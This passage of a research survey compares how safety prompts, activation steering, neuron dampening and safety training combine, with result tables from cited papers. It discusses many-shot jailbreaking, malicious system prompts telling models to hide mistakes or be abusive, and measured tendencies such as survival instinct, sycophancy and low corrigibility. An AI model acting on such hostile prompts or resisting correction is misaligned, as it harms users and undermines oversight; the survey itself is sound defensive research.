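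The effect of combining neuron dampening with a safety prompt on a model's general performance is mostly unknown. AURA raised the instruction-tuned model's perplexity on Wikipedia from 12.2 to 13.1, but the paper reports no perplexity, reasoning scores or human ratings with a prompt in place. Safety prompts alone can also make answers worse. In *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), two judge models compared Gemma 2 2B's answers to ordinary instructions with and without a safety prompt. They preferred the prompted answers in 42 and 46 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no difference. Steering every token to reduce toxicity gave similar results, at 43 and 45 per cent, but steering only the tokens that seemed to need it kept the figure above 50.

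### Later tests and SGM

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the prompt experiment. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) instead replicates DExperts, an older method that adjusts each word's probability using two extra models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. Eshraghi and colleagues compare a safety prompt with steering on RealToxicityPrompts, but as alternatives, not in combination. Their two selective methods changed toxicity more than the prompt did, except at the smallest steering budgets.

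*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) is the closest successor to AURA. The name is short for "Safety Glasses for MLLMs", and MLLMs are models that handle images as well as text. SGM keeps AURA's dampening formula but selects neurons using pairs of toxic and non-toxic answers about images. It dampens those neurons in the layers that process image and text together.

They also tested AURA itself on LLaVA-1.5-7B, selecting neurons from text alone. This was an outside test of AURA, but it used no safety prompts. With either AURA or SGM, 6 per cent of answers were harmful, compared with 44 per cent for the original model in the main experiment. But AURA cut many answers short. Of its 313 answers, 161 had fewer than 50 tokens, compared with three of SGM's. AURA also preserved less of the model's score on a general test of image understanding, 79 per cent compared with SGM's 93. RealToxicityPrompts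 would hardly reveal the shortened answers, because its continuations stop at 20 tokens.

Wang and colleagues did combine SGM with a prompt-based defence, called ECSO. In ECSO, the model answers first and then judges, in response to a second prompt, whether its own answer is harmful. If so, it writes a caption for the image and answers again from the caption alone, with an instruction to be safe. The combination works as a switch:

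1. The original model answers and judges its answer.
2. If it judges the answer harmful, ECSO's caption procedure produces the final answer, without SGM.
3. If it judges the answer harmless, the model answers again with SGM active, and that becomes the final answer.

So no final answer comes from both safeguards working at once. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4 and by human raters.

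| Model and judge | Neither | ECSO | SGM | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, GPT-4 | 45 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, humans | 48 | 19 | 5 | 5 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B, GPT-4 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B, humans | 22 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The combination beats SGM by at most 2 percentage points, and human raters found no difference for LLaVA. With 313 test examples, 1 point is about three answers. The switch can make answers more harmful because it removes SGM's protection on the inputs that the model classifies as most dangerous. This may have happened on one of the two image types tested, where 3 per cent of answers were harmful with SGM alone and 4 per cent with the combination. LLaVA refused 41 per cent of requests with ECSO and 0.2 per cent with SGM. The paper gives no refusal rate for the combination.

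SGM's results offer some support for the finding that dampening resists hostile instructions, because the test prompts told the models to describe images in explicitly toxic language. But the team had selected the neurons using toxic answers generated with the same kind of prompt. SGM was therefore prepared for the attacks it faced, whereas AURA was not prepared for "foolish" and "unethical".

Shortfalls also occur when no prompt is involved. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed a part of the final hidden state that lies along directions linked to toxic words. They applied this both alone and on top of DETOX, an earlier method that edits the weights to remove toxic directions. The table gives average toxicity ratings in per cent, with expected values calculated from the ratio rule.

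| Model | Neither | DETOX | Hidden-state change | Both | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.3 | 28.7 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.9 | 42.3 | 36.2 | 34.0 | 30.1 |

All three pairs fell short, and in Mistral-7B-SFT the pair was no better than the hidden-state change alone. These results are averages of the classifier's ratings, which avoids the distortion from counting the worst of 25 continuations. If AURA and a helpful prompt together fall short, the reason may therefore be less any special conflict between prompts and internal changes than the difficulty of removing the toxicity that a first safeguard leaves behind. Singh and colleagues list combining their method with prompt-level safety as future work.

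## Why prompts and steering may add on the log-odds scale

The log-odds rule never predicts an impossible score, but that is no reason to expect language models to follow it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They describe a model as having a *belief* about which of two ways of answering fits the conversation, where "belief" means only a probability that summarises the model's behaviour. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for one way of answering, and steering changes how likely that way was before the examples. If so, the two effects add in log-odds.

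### Evidence and starting point

Suppose the concept c is a psychopathic persona and c′ is any other way of answering. Bayes' rule gives the odds of c after the model has read a prompt x:

odds of c given x = [ p(c) / p(c′) ] × [ p(x given c) / p(x given c′) ]

The first bracket is the *prior odds*, before any prompt. The second is how many times as likely the prompt is under c as under c′. If the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the prompt is three times as likely under c, the odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25 per cent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

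In the prompts that Bigelow and colleagues study, the evidence consists of N earlier questions, each with the answer the persona would give. Every answer fits c and contradicts c′, so an ideal reasoner would treat each one as the same amount of evidence. Language models gain less from each further example. Earlier studies found that a model's prediction error on the nth example falls towards its minimum roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants, and the team discounts the evidence to match. Adding up these terms from the first example to the Nth gives approximately

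A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

With α at 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so 16 examples provide only four times as much as one.

The steering half of the account relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction in its activations. If that is right, a logistic classifier with weights w can read the belief from an activation h:

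log-odds of c = w · h + constant

Adding a steering vector d at strength m changes this to

w · (h + m × d) + constant = w · h + constant + m × (w · d)

The last term doesn't contain h, so the examples can change h without changing what steering adds. This is why the two effects add up. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the shift as a new prior because it is the same for every input, but the algebra is also consistent with a constant amount of extra evidence.

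Putting the two halves together gives

log-odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- m is the steering strength, which is negative when steering pushes away from c.
- a is the change in log-odds per unit of strength (w · d above).
- b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering.
- N is the number of examples.
- γ sets how much evidence the examples provide.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value.

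### Where behaviour switches

The model favours c once the log-odds rise above zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the switching point:

N* = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already positive, the model favours c without any examples.

The table shows the probability of c in per cent for the invented values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Examples | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
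|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 50 |
| 16 | 11.9 | 50 | 88.1 |
| 36 | 50 | 88.1 | 98.2 |
| 64 | 88.1 | 98.2 | 99.8 |

Without steering, the switch comes at 16 examples. Steering towards the persona brings it forward to 4, and steering away delays it to 36.

Each effect always adds the same amount of log-odds, but the gain in percentage points depends on the starting probability. From 1.8 per cent, four examples or one unit of steering adds 10 points, and the two together add 48. With 36 examples in the prompt, the probability is already 88.1 per cent, so the same unit of steering adds only 10 points.

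Two safeguards can show diminishing returns without conflicting. If a safeguard adds one unit to the log-odds of a safe answer, it raises the share of safe answers from 50 to 73 per cent. If other safeguards have already raised that share to 95.3 per cent, the same unit raises it only to 98.2. A developer who counts percentage points would see a gain of 23 in the first case and 3 in the second, although the safeguard adds the same amount to the log-odds in both.

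Near the switching point, a small change in log-odds can have a large effect on the probability. In the invented example, changing m from 0 to −0.5 subtracts one unit of log-odds. With no examples in the prompt, this lowers the probability of the persona's answer from 1.8 per cent to 0.7, and a developer might conclude that the steering is hardly worth having. With 16 examples, it lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 27. The switch is steep but continuous, since one unit of log-odds never moves a probability by more than 25 points. It looks more abrupt when each example or step of steering shifts the log-odds by more units.

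This is relevant to *many-shot jailbreaking*, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of behaviour the model is supposed to avoid. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used a related formula to predict when such examples bring back behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed. If evidence keeps accumulating, steering at a fixed strength can only delay the switch. With the invented values, holding the probability at 50 per cent requires m = −2 against 64 examples and m = −6 against 256.

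### The tests

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five sets of 1,000 statements. Three sets describe psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether it would say each statement. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general preference for one word couldn't produce the result.

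The team put up to 128 answered questions into the prompt and added a steering vector at layer 12. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" instead of sampling answers. For every combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths, they averaged the results over 100 random selections of examples. They then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to the 725 averages for each persona.

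The researchers tested the predictions by repeatedly leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitting the constants to the rest and predicting the missing results. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five personas, and the correlation for the switching points was 0.97.

The formula also worked well for other models. The corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for both measures in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, the correlation for behaviour was again 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that Llama-3.1-8B already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

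One test used sentences from financial news instead of personas. The team systematically swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so the model had to learn their new meanings from examples. Steering pushed the model towards or away from the swapped labels. The correlation was 0.96, even though there were three possible answers and the model needed many more examples than for the personas.

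These results are good evidence that a formula without an interaction term can describe the joint behaviour, because a strong interaction would have been hard to fit with only four constants. The results are weaker evidence that separate effects predict joint ones. The team fitted the constants to the whole grid, including hundreds of conditions with both examples and steering, and the held-out strengths lay mostly between strengths used for fitting. A stricter test would estimate *a* from runs without examples, estimate γ and α from runs without steering, and then predict every combination.

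A high correlation can also hide systematic errors. If every prediction were 5 points too high, the correlation would still be perfect. Much of the grid is long plateaus near 100 per cent, which many S-shaped formulas would predict correctly. Because the results are averaged, the formula describes a typical set of examples, and a particular prompt could behave quite differently.

### From examples to instructions and free text

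A safety prompt usually contains instructions rather than dozens of answered questions, so it has no obvious value for N. Bayes' rule applies to any text, and one could replace γN^(1−α) with a constant for each safety prompt. The account would then become the log-odds rule for two safeguards. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test this extension.

Instructions and examples may work differently inside a model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, taught models simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, through either examples or a written instruction. They identified the 20 attention heads that contributed most in each case. Only four heads appeared on both lists for Llama-3.1-8B, and seven for Llama-3.2-3B.

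The effects of different heads could still add. Davidson and colleagues built one vector from each set of heads, and adding both to the model usually improved accuracy more than adding either one alone. But in some models and tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from stronger steering.

The persona tests also measure only one word of output. Heyman and Vandeputte showed that the strength of a prompt's effect varies from token to token, and we can't tell from a yes-or-no answer how that variation affects a longer text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They steered models towards concepts such as joy, depression and evil, sampled 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The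 share of continuations with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as steering increased. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

Their theory explains the S shape without referring to belief. In a simplified model, steering adds a fixed amount per unit of strength to each token's logit. Suppose a prompt gives "Yes" a logit of 1 and "No" a logit of 3, so that the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are −2. If steering adds 1.5 to the "Yes" logit and subtracts 0.5 from the "No" logit, the log-odds rise to 0. They would rise by the same 2 units after any other prompt. This follows from how softmax turns logits into probabilities, so additive log-odds in a two-way choice don't show that the model is weighing evidence. In a real transformer, later layers and normalisation can change how much steering adds.

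Some models may not respond to steering. It had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the belief nonlinearly, that their method may have produced a poor vector, or that the model may not represent the concept distinctly. In the models that did respond, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers.

### When the push is too strong

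Bigelow and colleagues limited their main analysis to moderate steering. At higher strengths, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 50 per cent, even with many examples in the prompt. The strength at which this happened differed between personas.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why very strong steering could cancel the effect of a prompt. Before a transformer predicts the next word, it normalises its final vector, which removes most of the information about the vector's length. If the steering vector is large enough, it determines almost the entire direction of the normalised vector. The logits then no longer depend on the input, so adding a safety prompt doesn't change them.

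The damage may begin well before that. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which built on the first version of the belief account from November 2025, compared steering vectors with two kinds of weight change in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For all three, the log-odds of the target behaviour rose almost linearly at low strengths, then bent and levelled off. The log-odds of a coherent answer to the question were highest near zero strength and fell as the intervention grew stronger.

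Xu and colleagues suggest that strong interventions push activations out of the region that the rest of the model has learned to interpret. Their formula, in slightly different notation, is

log-odds = (a·m + β) × D(m) + b

Here β is the contribution of the unsteered activation. D(m) is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the activation leaves the familiar region. At low steering strengths, D(m) is close to 1, so the formula reduces to addition.

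This formula implies that steering and a safety prompt would together do less than the sum of their separate effects, although the team didn't test the combination. A safety prompt would change β, and D multiplies both β and the steering term. If the prompt subtracts 2 from the log-odds of a harmful answer when D is 1, it subtracts only 1 when D is 0.5. Strong steering would therefore weaken the prompt even if the two didn't interact in any other way. The formula fits very well, with R² (the share of variation it explains) above 0.95 in most settings, but its general form has nine adjustable constants for a single curve, so the good fit is only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

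Mild steering also does less damage relative to its benefit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive that weak steering raises a model's average prediction error in proportion to the square of its strength, and their measurements on a million tokens of web text show the expected U shape. In that range, halving the strength removes about three quarters of the added error while keeping half of the log-odds benefit. This favours pairing mild steering with a prompt, provided the prompt itself does little harm.

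Steering in a straight line can also change beliefs that nobody intended to change. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers, from which it learned to predict numbers with the right average and spread. As the average changed, the model's activations followed a curved path. When the team steered in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700, the predictions at the halfway point averaged about 500 but were far too spread out. Steering along the curve largely avoided this. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the set-up and also finds curved paths. Personas and toxicity may have simpler geometry, but the linear representation hypothesis doesn't hold everywhere.

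### Is the model really updating beliefs?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Suppose a model reads the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts the result of another. If it first invents several more patients and adds them to the list, its average prediction should stay the same, because invented patients provide no new information. Exact Bayesian reasoning has this property whenever the order of the patients doesn't matter. In experiments with simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it in some settings, particularly after generating long sequences. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

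*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* reports another departure. When choosing between options, language models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from worse ones. Every example in the persona experiments supported the persona, so those experiments couldn't have revealed an asymmetry between supporting and opposing evidence. A prompt that mixes hostile examples with safe ones might therefore not follow the formula.

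These objections affect the explanation more than the fitted curve. Bigelow and colleagues had already departed from exact Bayesian counting by discounting later examples, since an exact reasoner in their set-up would have an α of 0. Log-odds could still add for a reason closer to the softmax argument, and a developer who only wants predictions doesn't need to know which explanation is correct.

### The shortfall that would remain

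Two safeguards may remove fewer percentage points together than the sum of their separate effects because those effects add on the log-odds scale. A combined effect smaller than log-odds addition predicts would need another explanation.

In Suau and colleagues' experiment with neuron dampening, the expected toxicity score for a prompt combined with AURA, averaged over the 11 helpful prompts, is 9.9 per cent if percentage-point reductions add and 13.3 per cent if log-odds changes add. The observed average was 16.6 per cent. Log-odds addition accounts for about half of the gap between the percentage-point prediction and the observed score, leaving more than 3 points unexplained.

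Adding effects on the log-odds scale doesn't explain any of the shortfall against the ratio rule, which predicts 14.0 per cent. A one-unit drop in log-odds removes 46 per cent of harmful answers when half of all answers are harmful, but 62 per cent when only 4.7 per cent are. A prompt that kept its full strength in log-odds would therefore have cut harmful output by a larger proportion with AURA than without it. Instead, the average helpful prompt lowered the log-odds of the score by 0.34 on the original model and by only 0.06 with AURA.

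These results don't refute Bigelow and colleagues' account, because AURA scales neuron responses instead of adding a fixed vector. Their derivation assumes that an intervention shifts the log-odds equally for every input. AURA's effect on Falcon-7B was weaker after toxic openings even on the log-odds scale, so the effect could also vary with the safety prompt.

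## Steering combined with written instructions

If the belief-updating account is right, the effects of a steering vector and a prompt should add in log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues tested this with worked examples rather than written instructions. The closest evidence on instructions comes from formatting instructions, system prompts that encourage or discourage a behaviour, and malicious system prompts.

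### Format, length and forbidden words

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) turned instructions into steering vectors. For requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", they recorded the activation at the last token with and without an added instruction to answer in JSON, then averaged the difference over many requests. They tested the vectors on Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Mistral 7B. A simple program can check whether an answer is in JSON or contains a comma, so the compliance scores don't depend on a classifier.

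On 163 requests about format, models given neither the written instruction nor steering complied about 10 per cent of the time, usually by accident. Steering alone raised compliance to about 30 per cent. The written instruction alone raised it to between 60 and 90 per cent, depending on the model, and adding steering to the instruction raised it noticeably further in two of the four models.

In round figures, steering alone raised the rate from 10 to 30 per cent, which multiplies the odds by roughly 3.9. If steering multiplied the odds by as much on top of an instruction, a model at 60 per cent would reach 85, and one at 90 would reach 97. Gains that large would probably have been noticeable in all four models, so steering seems to have added less when the instruction was there.

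The method makes this likely, because it adds only what is missing:

strength = average position with the instruction − current position

Here "position" means how far an activation extends along the steering direction. Suppose the average position with the instruction is 10. If an activation without the instruction is at 2, steering adds 8 to bring it to 10. If the instruction has already moved the activation to 9, steering adds only 1.

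The experiment isn't a clean test of whether the gains add up either, because the steering used with the instruction often differs from the steering tested alone. The team chose the steering layer separately for each condition, which is sensible engineering. For lowercase text in Phi-3, they used layer 18 without the instruction and layer 30 with it. They also left steering off wherever it brought no improvement on validation data. As a result, with the instruction present, they steered for 10 of 12 format instructions in Phi-3 but only about half in Gemma 2 9B.

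Steering added more consistently to written instructions that limited length. With no written limit, increasing the strength of a conciseness vector shortened one of Phi-3's film plots from 324 words to 23. When 200 requests also asked for at most one, two, three, four or five sentences, a single conciseness vector at a fixed strength improved compliance with every limit. Imprecise steering can work well with "at most" limits because a response that is shorter than necessary still complies. But vectors for an exact number of sentences also significantly improved compliance for four of the five lengths.

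Unexpectedly, many of the vectors built from instructions not to use a word made that word *more* likely. For example, the vector for avoiding "books" promoted "books". Building a vector for including the word and then subtracting it worked better. When told not to use "step", Phi-3 still wrote "by following these steps", and steering removed the phrase. Perhaps naming a word to forbid it partly activates it. That might also help explain why AURA combined worst with prompts that only prohibited things, although nobody has tested the connection.

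To measure answer quality, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about each request and count how many the answer satisfied. Steering on top of a format instruction lowered quality slightly in three models but not in Gemma 2 2B. Steering without the instruction lowered quality a little more, about as much as adding the written instruction did. A few answers failed badly. One repeated itself in capital letters, and another listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the 13 original colonies.

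### System prompts for and against a behaviour

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) report all the scores that the prediction rules need. They wrote system prompts to ask Llama 2 13B Chat to show a behaviour or its opposite, and combined each prompt with a steering vector added or subtracted at layer 13. They tested seven behaviours with 50 two-option questions each, and recorded the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour.

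Corrigibility (accepting changes that people make to the model) and refusal are desirable here. The other five behaviours are unwanted, including myopic reward, which means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The table shows the results when the prompt and the vector both pushed in the safer direction. Figures are percentages, and the expected scores are new calculations that assume log-odds add.

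| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt | Steering | Both | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (higher is safer) | 57 | 79 | 83 | 93 | 93 |
| Refusal (higher is safer) | 78 | 95 | 86 | 92 | 97 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 22 | 22 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Hallucination | 54 | 47 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
| Myopic reward | 49 | 43 | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Survival instinct | 35 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 20 |
| Sycophancy | 63 | 60 | 56 | 55 | 53 |

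Corrigibility matched the prediction, whereas the points rule would have given an impossible 105 per cent. The other six pairs fell short of their predictions by 1 to 8 points. Only three pairs beat the better of the two safeguards used alone, and for myopic reward and sycophancy the margin was 1 or 2 points. For refusal and survival instinct, adding steering to the prompt made the result slightly worse.

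Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering can change behaviour beyond what prompting achieves. That is true of most of these pairs, but only in comparison with the prompt alone.

The team added the vector only after the end of the prompt, so the model had already processed the instructions normally. The vector therefore can't have caused the shortfall by disrupting that processing, though such disruption might explain AURA's results.

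A likelier cause is that the model always gives the unwanted answer to some questions, whatever the prompt or steering. Suppose this is true of a quarter of the survival questions. If log-odds add exactly on the rest, the expected score rises from 20 to 25 per cent, which removes more than half of the gap. The quarter is a made-up figure, but the scores do seem to have hit a floor, since the prompt, the vector and the two combined all ended between 26 and 28 per cent.

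In this model, scores had more room to move in the harmful direction. When the prompt and the vector both encouraged the unsafe answer, the combined effect matched the log-odds prediction to within about a point or exceeded it for all seven pairs. For example, the hallucination score reached 87 per cent when both encouraged hallucination, compared with a predicted 77. The refusal score fell to 41 per cent when both discouraged refusal, compared with a predicted 51. When both encouraged good behaviour, the combined effect was usually smaller than predicted.

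### When the prompt and the vector disagree

The same experiment includes system prompts that instruct the model to produce the unsafe behaviour while steering is used to reduce it. The expected scores are again calculated by assuming that log-odds add.

| Behaviour | Hostile prompt alone | With protective steering | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (higher is safer) | 53 | 59 | 81 |
| Refusal (higher is safer) | 74 | 83 | 83 |
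| Coordination with other AIs | 34 | 28 | 31 |
| Hallucination | 52 | 47 | 40 |
| Myopic reward | 81 | 48 | 78 |
| Survival instinct | 52 | 29 | 44 |
| Sycophancy | 67 | 57 | 60 |

For six of the seven behaviours, the steered model under a hostile prompt was safer than the original model with no prompt; the exception was coordination with other AIs. In every case, the steered model was less safe with the hostile prompt than without it. AURA's results under hostile prompts followed much the same pattern.

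The two largest misses are in opposite directions. Steering almost erased the hostile prompt's effect on myopic reward, while the hostile prompt almost erased steering's effect on corrigibility. For both behaviours, though, the score rose well above its starting point only when neither the prompt nor the vector pushed it down. This helps when suppressing an unwanted behaviour but makes a wanted one harder to increase. I don't know why this happens, and two behaviours in one model are too few to establish a general rule.

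Across all 28 combinations of a prompt and a vector, including safe prompts with harmful steering, the log-odds rule was off by about 6 points on average and the points rule by about 7. These results for instructions are disappointing given how well the belief-updating formula fitted worked examples, though the comparison isn't quite fair because these predictions, unlike that formula, use only the separate effects. With 50 questions per behaviour and no uncertainty intervals, the smaller errors may also be noise.

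These scores measure the choice of one letter, but results from free text give some support to the finding about harmful pushes. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) steered models as they wrote summaries, with and without a matching prompt. Steering towards toxicity needed a strength above 1.5 to produce many toxic summaries, but with a prompt that also encouraged toxicity, any positive strength greatly increased their number. Log-odds addition would produce this pattern if the prompt alone left the model just short of the switching point. The paper compares the combination with steering alone, so it provides less evidence about how much steering adds to a prompt.

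How much steering helps also depends on the behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which tested Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and misaligned behaviours (71.3 against 69.4). It did far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). A vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but seems poorly suited to supplying facts about a person. Most safety behaviours are closer to tendencies, which favours steering, but the study didn't test the two methods together.

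### Malicious system prompts

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, April 2026) tested steering against stronger prompts on newer and larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. To make the models misbehave in a controlled way, the researchers used malicious system prompts that told them to conceal their own mistakes, be dismissive towards people in distress, or be abusive.

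The team compared three ways of steering. *Uniform steering* adds the usual fixed vector. The other two methods use a classifier's boundary between good and bad activations, and change only the tokens on the bad side. One moves each of those tokens to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the boundary, so worse tokens move farther. For example, if the boundary is at 0 and the target is 5, the target method moves tokens at −3 and −0.1 to 5, while a plain reflection moves them to 3 and 0.1.

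The settings used in practice were much stronger than that. The mirror method worked best at three or four times the plain reflection. For honesty, the target was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers. This is still a strong intervention, but less extreme than it sounds, because the team calculated the standard deviation from whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens.

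A judge model, GPT-oss-120B, scored the answers from 0 to 100. In the table, higher is better.

| Model and trait | Aligned prompt | Malicious prompt | With uniform steering | With target method | With mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Llama, compassion | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Llama, non-toxicity | 89 | 20 | 85 | 83 | 79 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
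| Qwen, compassion | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |
| Qwen, non-toxicity | 92 | 21 | 86 | 92 | 93 |

Steering recovered most of the lost compassion and nearly all of the lost non-toxicity, but the mirror method regained only 37 per cent of the honesty Qwen had lost under the malicious prompt. The team appears to have chosen layers and strengths using the same kind of scores it reports, which would make the reported scores somewhat optimistic. A better check is MASK, an outside benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The same honesty vector raised Llama's MASK score from 54 per cent to between 76 and 81 per cent, depending on the method.

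The most informative result for combining prompts and steering is that steering works better when it also covers the prompt's tokens. The scores above come from steering every token, including those of the malicious prompt. When the team steered only the tokens of the answer, Llama's honesty score under uniform steering fell from 75 to 38, not far above the 24 it scored with no steering. Under the other two methods, it fell to 42. Compassion fell less, to 62 with all three methods. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens its influence before the model starts to answer.

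Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, also find that intervening on the prompt works well. Their vectors act on only a few prompt tokens and affect the answer when later tokens attend to those positions. With suitable training, these vectors introduce a chosen concept more effectively than vectors that act on the whole text, and they offer a better balance between general ability and resistance to attempts to suppress the concept.

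If steering protects a model by weakening a malicious prompt, it could also weaken a safety prompt. Uniform steering shifts the tokens of both equally. The two threshold methods would leave a safety prompt unchanged if all its tokens lay on the correct side of the boundary. This isn't guaranteed, since in Llama even ordinary benchmark text lay near or below the boundary for honesty.

### The price in coherence and ability

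Honesty steering reduced coherence fairly little. On Llama, coherence fell from 94 under the malicious prompt to between 87 and 89, and on Qwen it barely changed. Losses could be much larger on the tests of ability, which use ordinary questions instead of malicious prompts. Llama scored 82.2 per cent on MMLU without steering, 78.9 with honesty steering using the mirror method, and 65.8 using the target method. Uniform steering lowered the score by about 13 points. The target method did badly on Llama because so much harmless text fell below its boundary. Qwen didn't have that problem, and the target method lowered its score by less than 1 point.

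Uniform steering against toxicity is the clearest warning that a model can score well on non-toxicity and coherence and still lose ability. At strength 3, it raised Llama's non-toxicity score to 85 with a coherence of 90.5, but a judge comparing answers to ordinary instructions preferred the steered model's to the unsteered model's only 6 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no loss. The team measured ability at a slightly later layer than toxicity, so the two results don't describe exactly the same intervention. At every strength tested, the win rate stayed between 49 and 53 per cent for the mirror method and between 44 and 51 per cent for the target method.

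The methods also differed in long conversations. Over ten turns with a distressed user, all three kept Llama compassionate, but uniform steering made it increasingly repetitive, which a test of single answers would have missed. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4 per cent to 18 per cent.

The choice of method therefore matters more to a developer than the safety scores alone would indicate. On Llama, the mirror method scored 13 points lower on honesty than uniform steering but about 10 points higher on MMLU. If adding a safety prompt could make up those 13 points with little downside, the combination would be a good choice, but the study doesn't test that.

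### Steering a fine-tuned model

Steering can also be combined with fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the multiple-choice questions they had used to build their vectors, then steered the fine-tuned models. Steering moved behaviour further than fine-tuning in both directions for only three of the seven behaviours, and adding the refusal vector to a model fine-tuned to refuse made it refuse less. However, steering added more in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. For instance, fine-tuning against sycophancy on two-option questions didn't carry over to free text, but steering did.

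Herbster and colleagues tested the reverse case, a model damaged by fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated topics too, and steered it with the honesty vector from the original model. Fine-tuning had lowered its honesty on MASK from 56 to 46 per cent, and steering raised it to between 75 and 79, above the original level. Fine-tuning had also raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 41 per cent, and steering lowered it to between 21 and 24, undoing about half of the increase.

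### The missing condition

Herbster and colleagues nearly ran the experiment that would settle how safety prompts and steering combine. They report scores for the aligned prompt, the malicious prompt, and the malicious prompt with steering, but not for the aligned prompt with steering. Adding that score might not help much, because Llama already scores 93 for honesty with the aligned prompt, which leaves little room for steering to improve it. Testing steering with a weaker safety prompt would be more informative.

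A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that reports all four conditions for a safety prompt and a steering vector. It didn't cover system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, so such measurements may exist for frontier models. The evidence here comes from open models with at most 70 billion weights, and the only full set of scores comes from a 13-billion-weight model released in 2023.

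## Safety prompts combined with safety training

Safety training changes a model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests without being told to. Most chat models have had some, so a developer who adds a safety prompt is usually combining two safeguards. Few studies have tested the same model with and without the training. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) report results for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, with neither safeguard, with each one alone, and with both. They tested 28 defences (13 single methods and 15 combinations) on versions with 7 and 13 billion weights.

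### A general shift or better separation

The single methods fall into four groups: safety prompts, changes to training or decoding, rewriting the user's query, and adding random noise to it. To compare them, Long and colleagues asked the larger model whether it would comply with each query or refuse it, and recorded the probability it gave to refusing. They asked twice, with the option labels swapped, and averaged the results. They then calculated two measures:

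mean shift = average refusal probability with the defence − average without it

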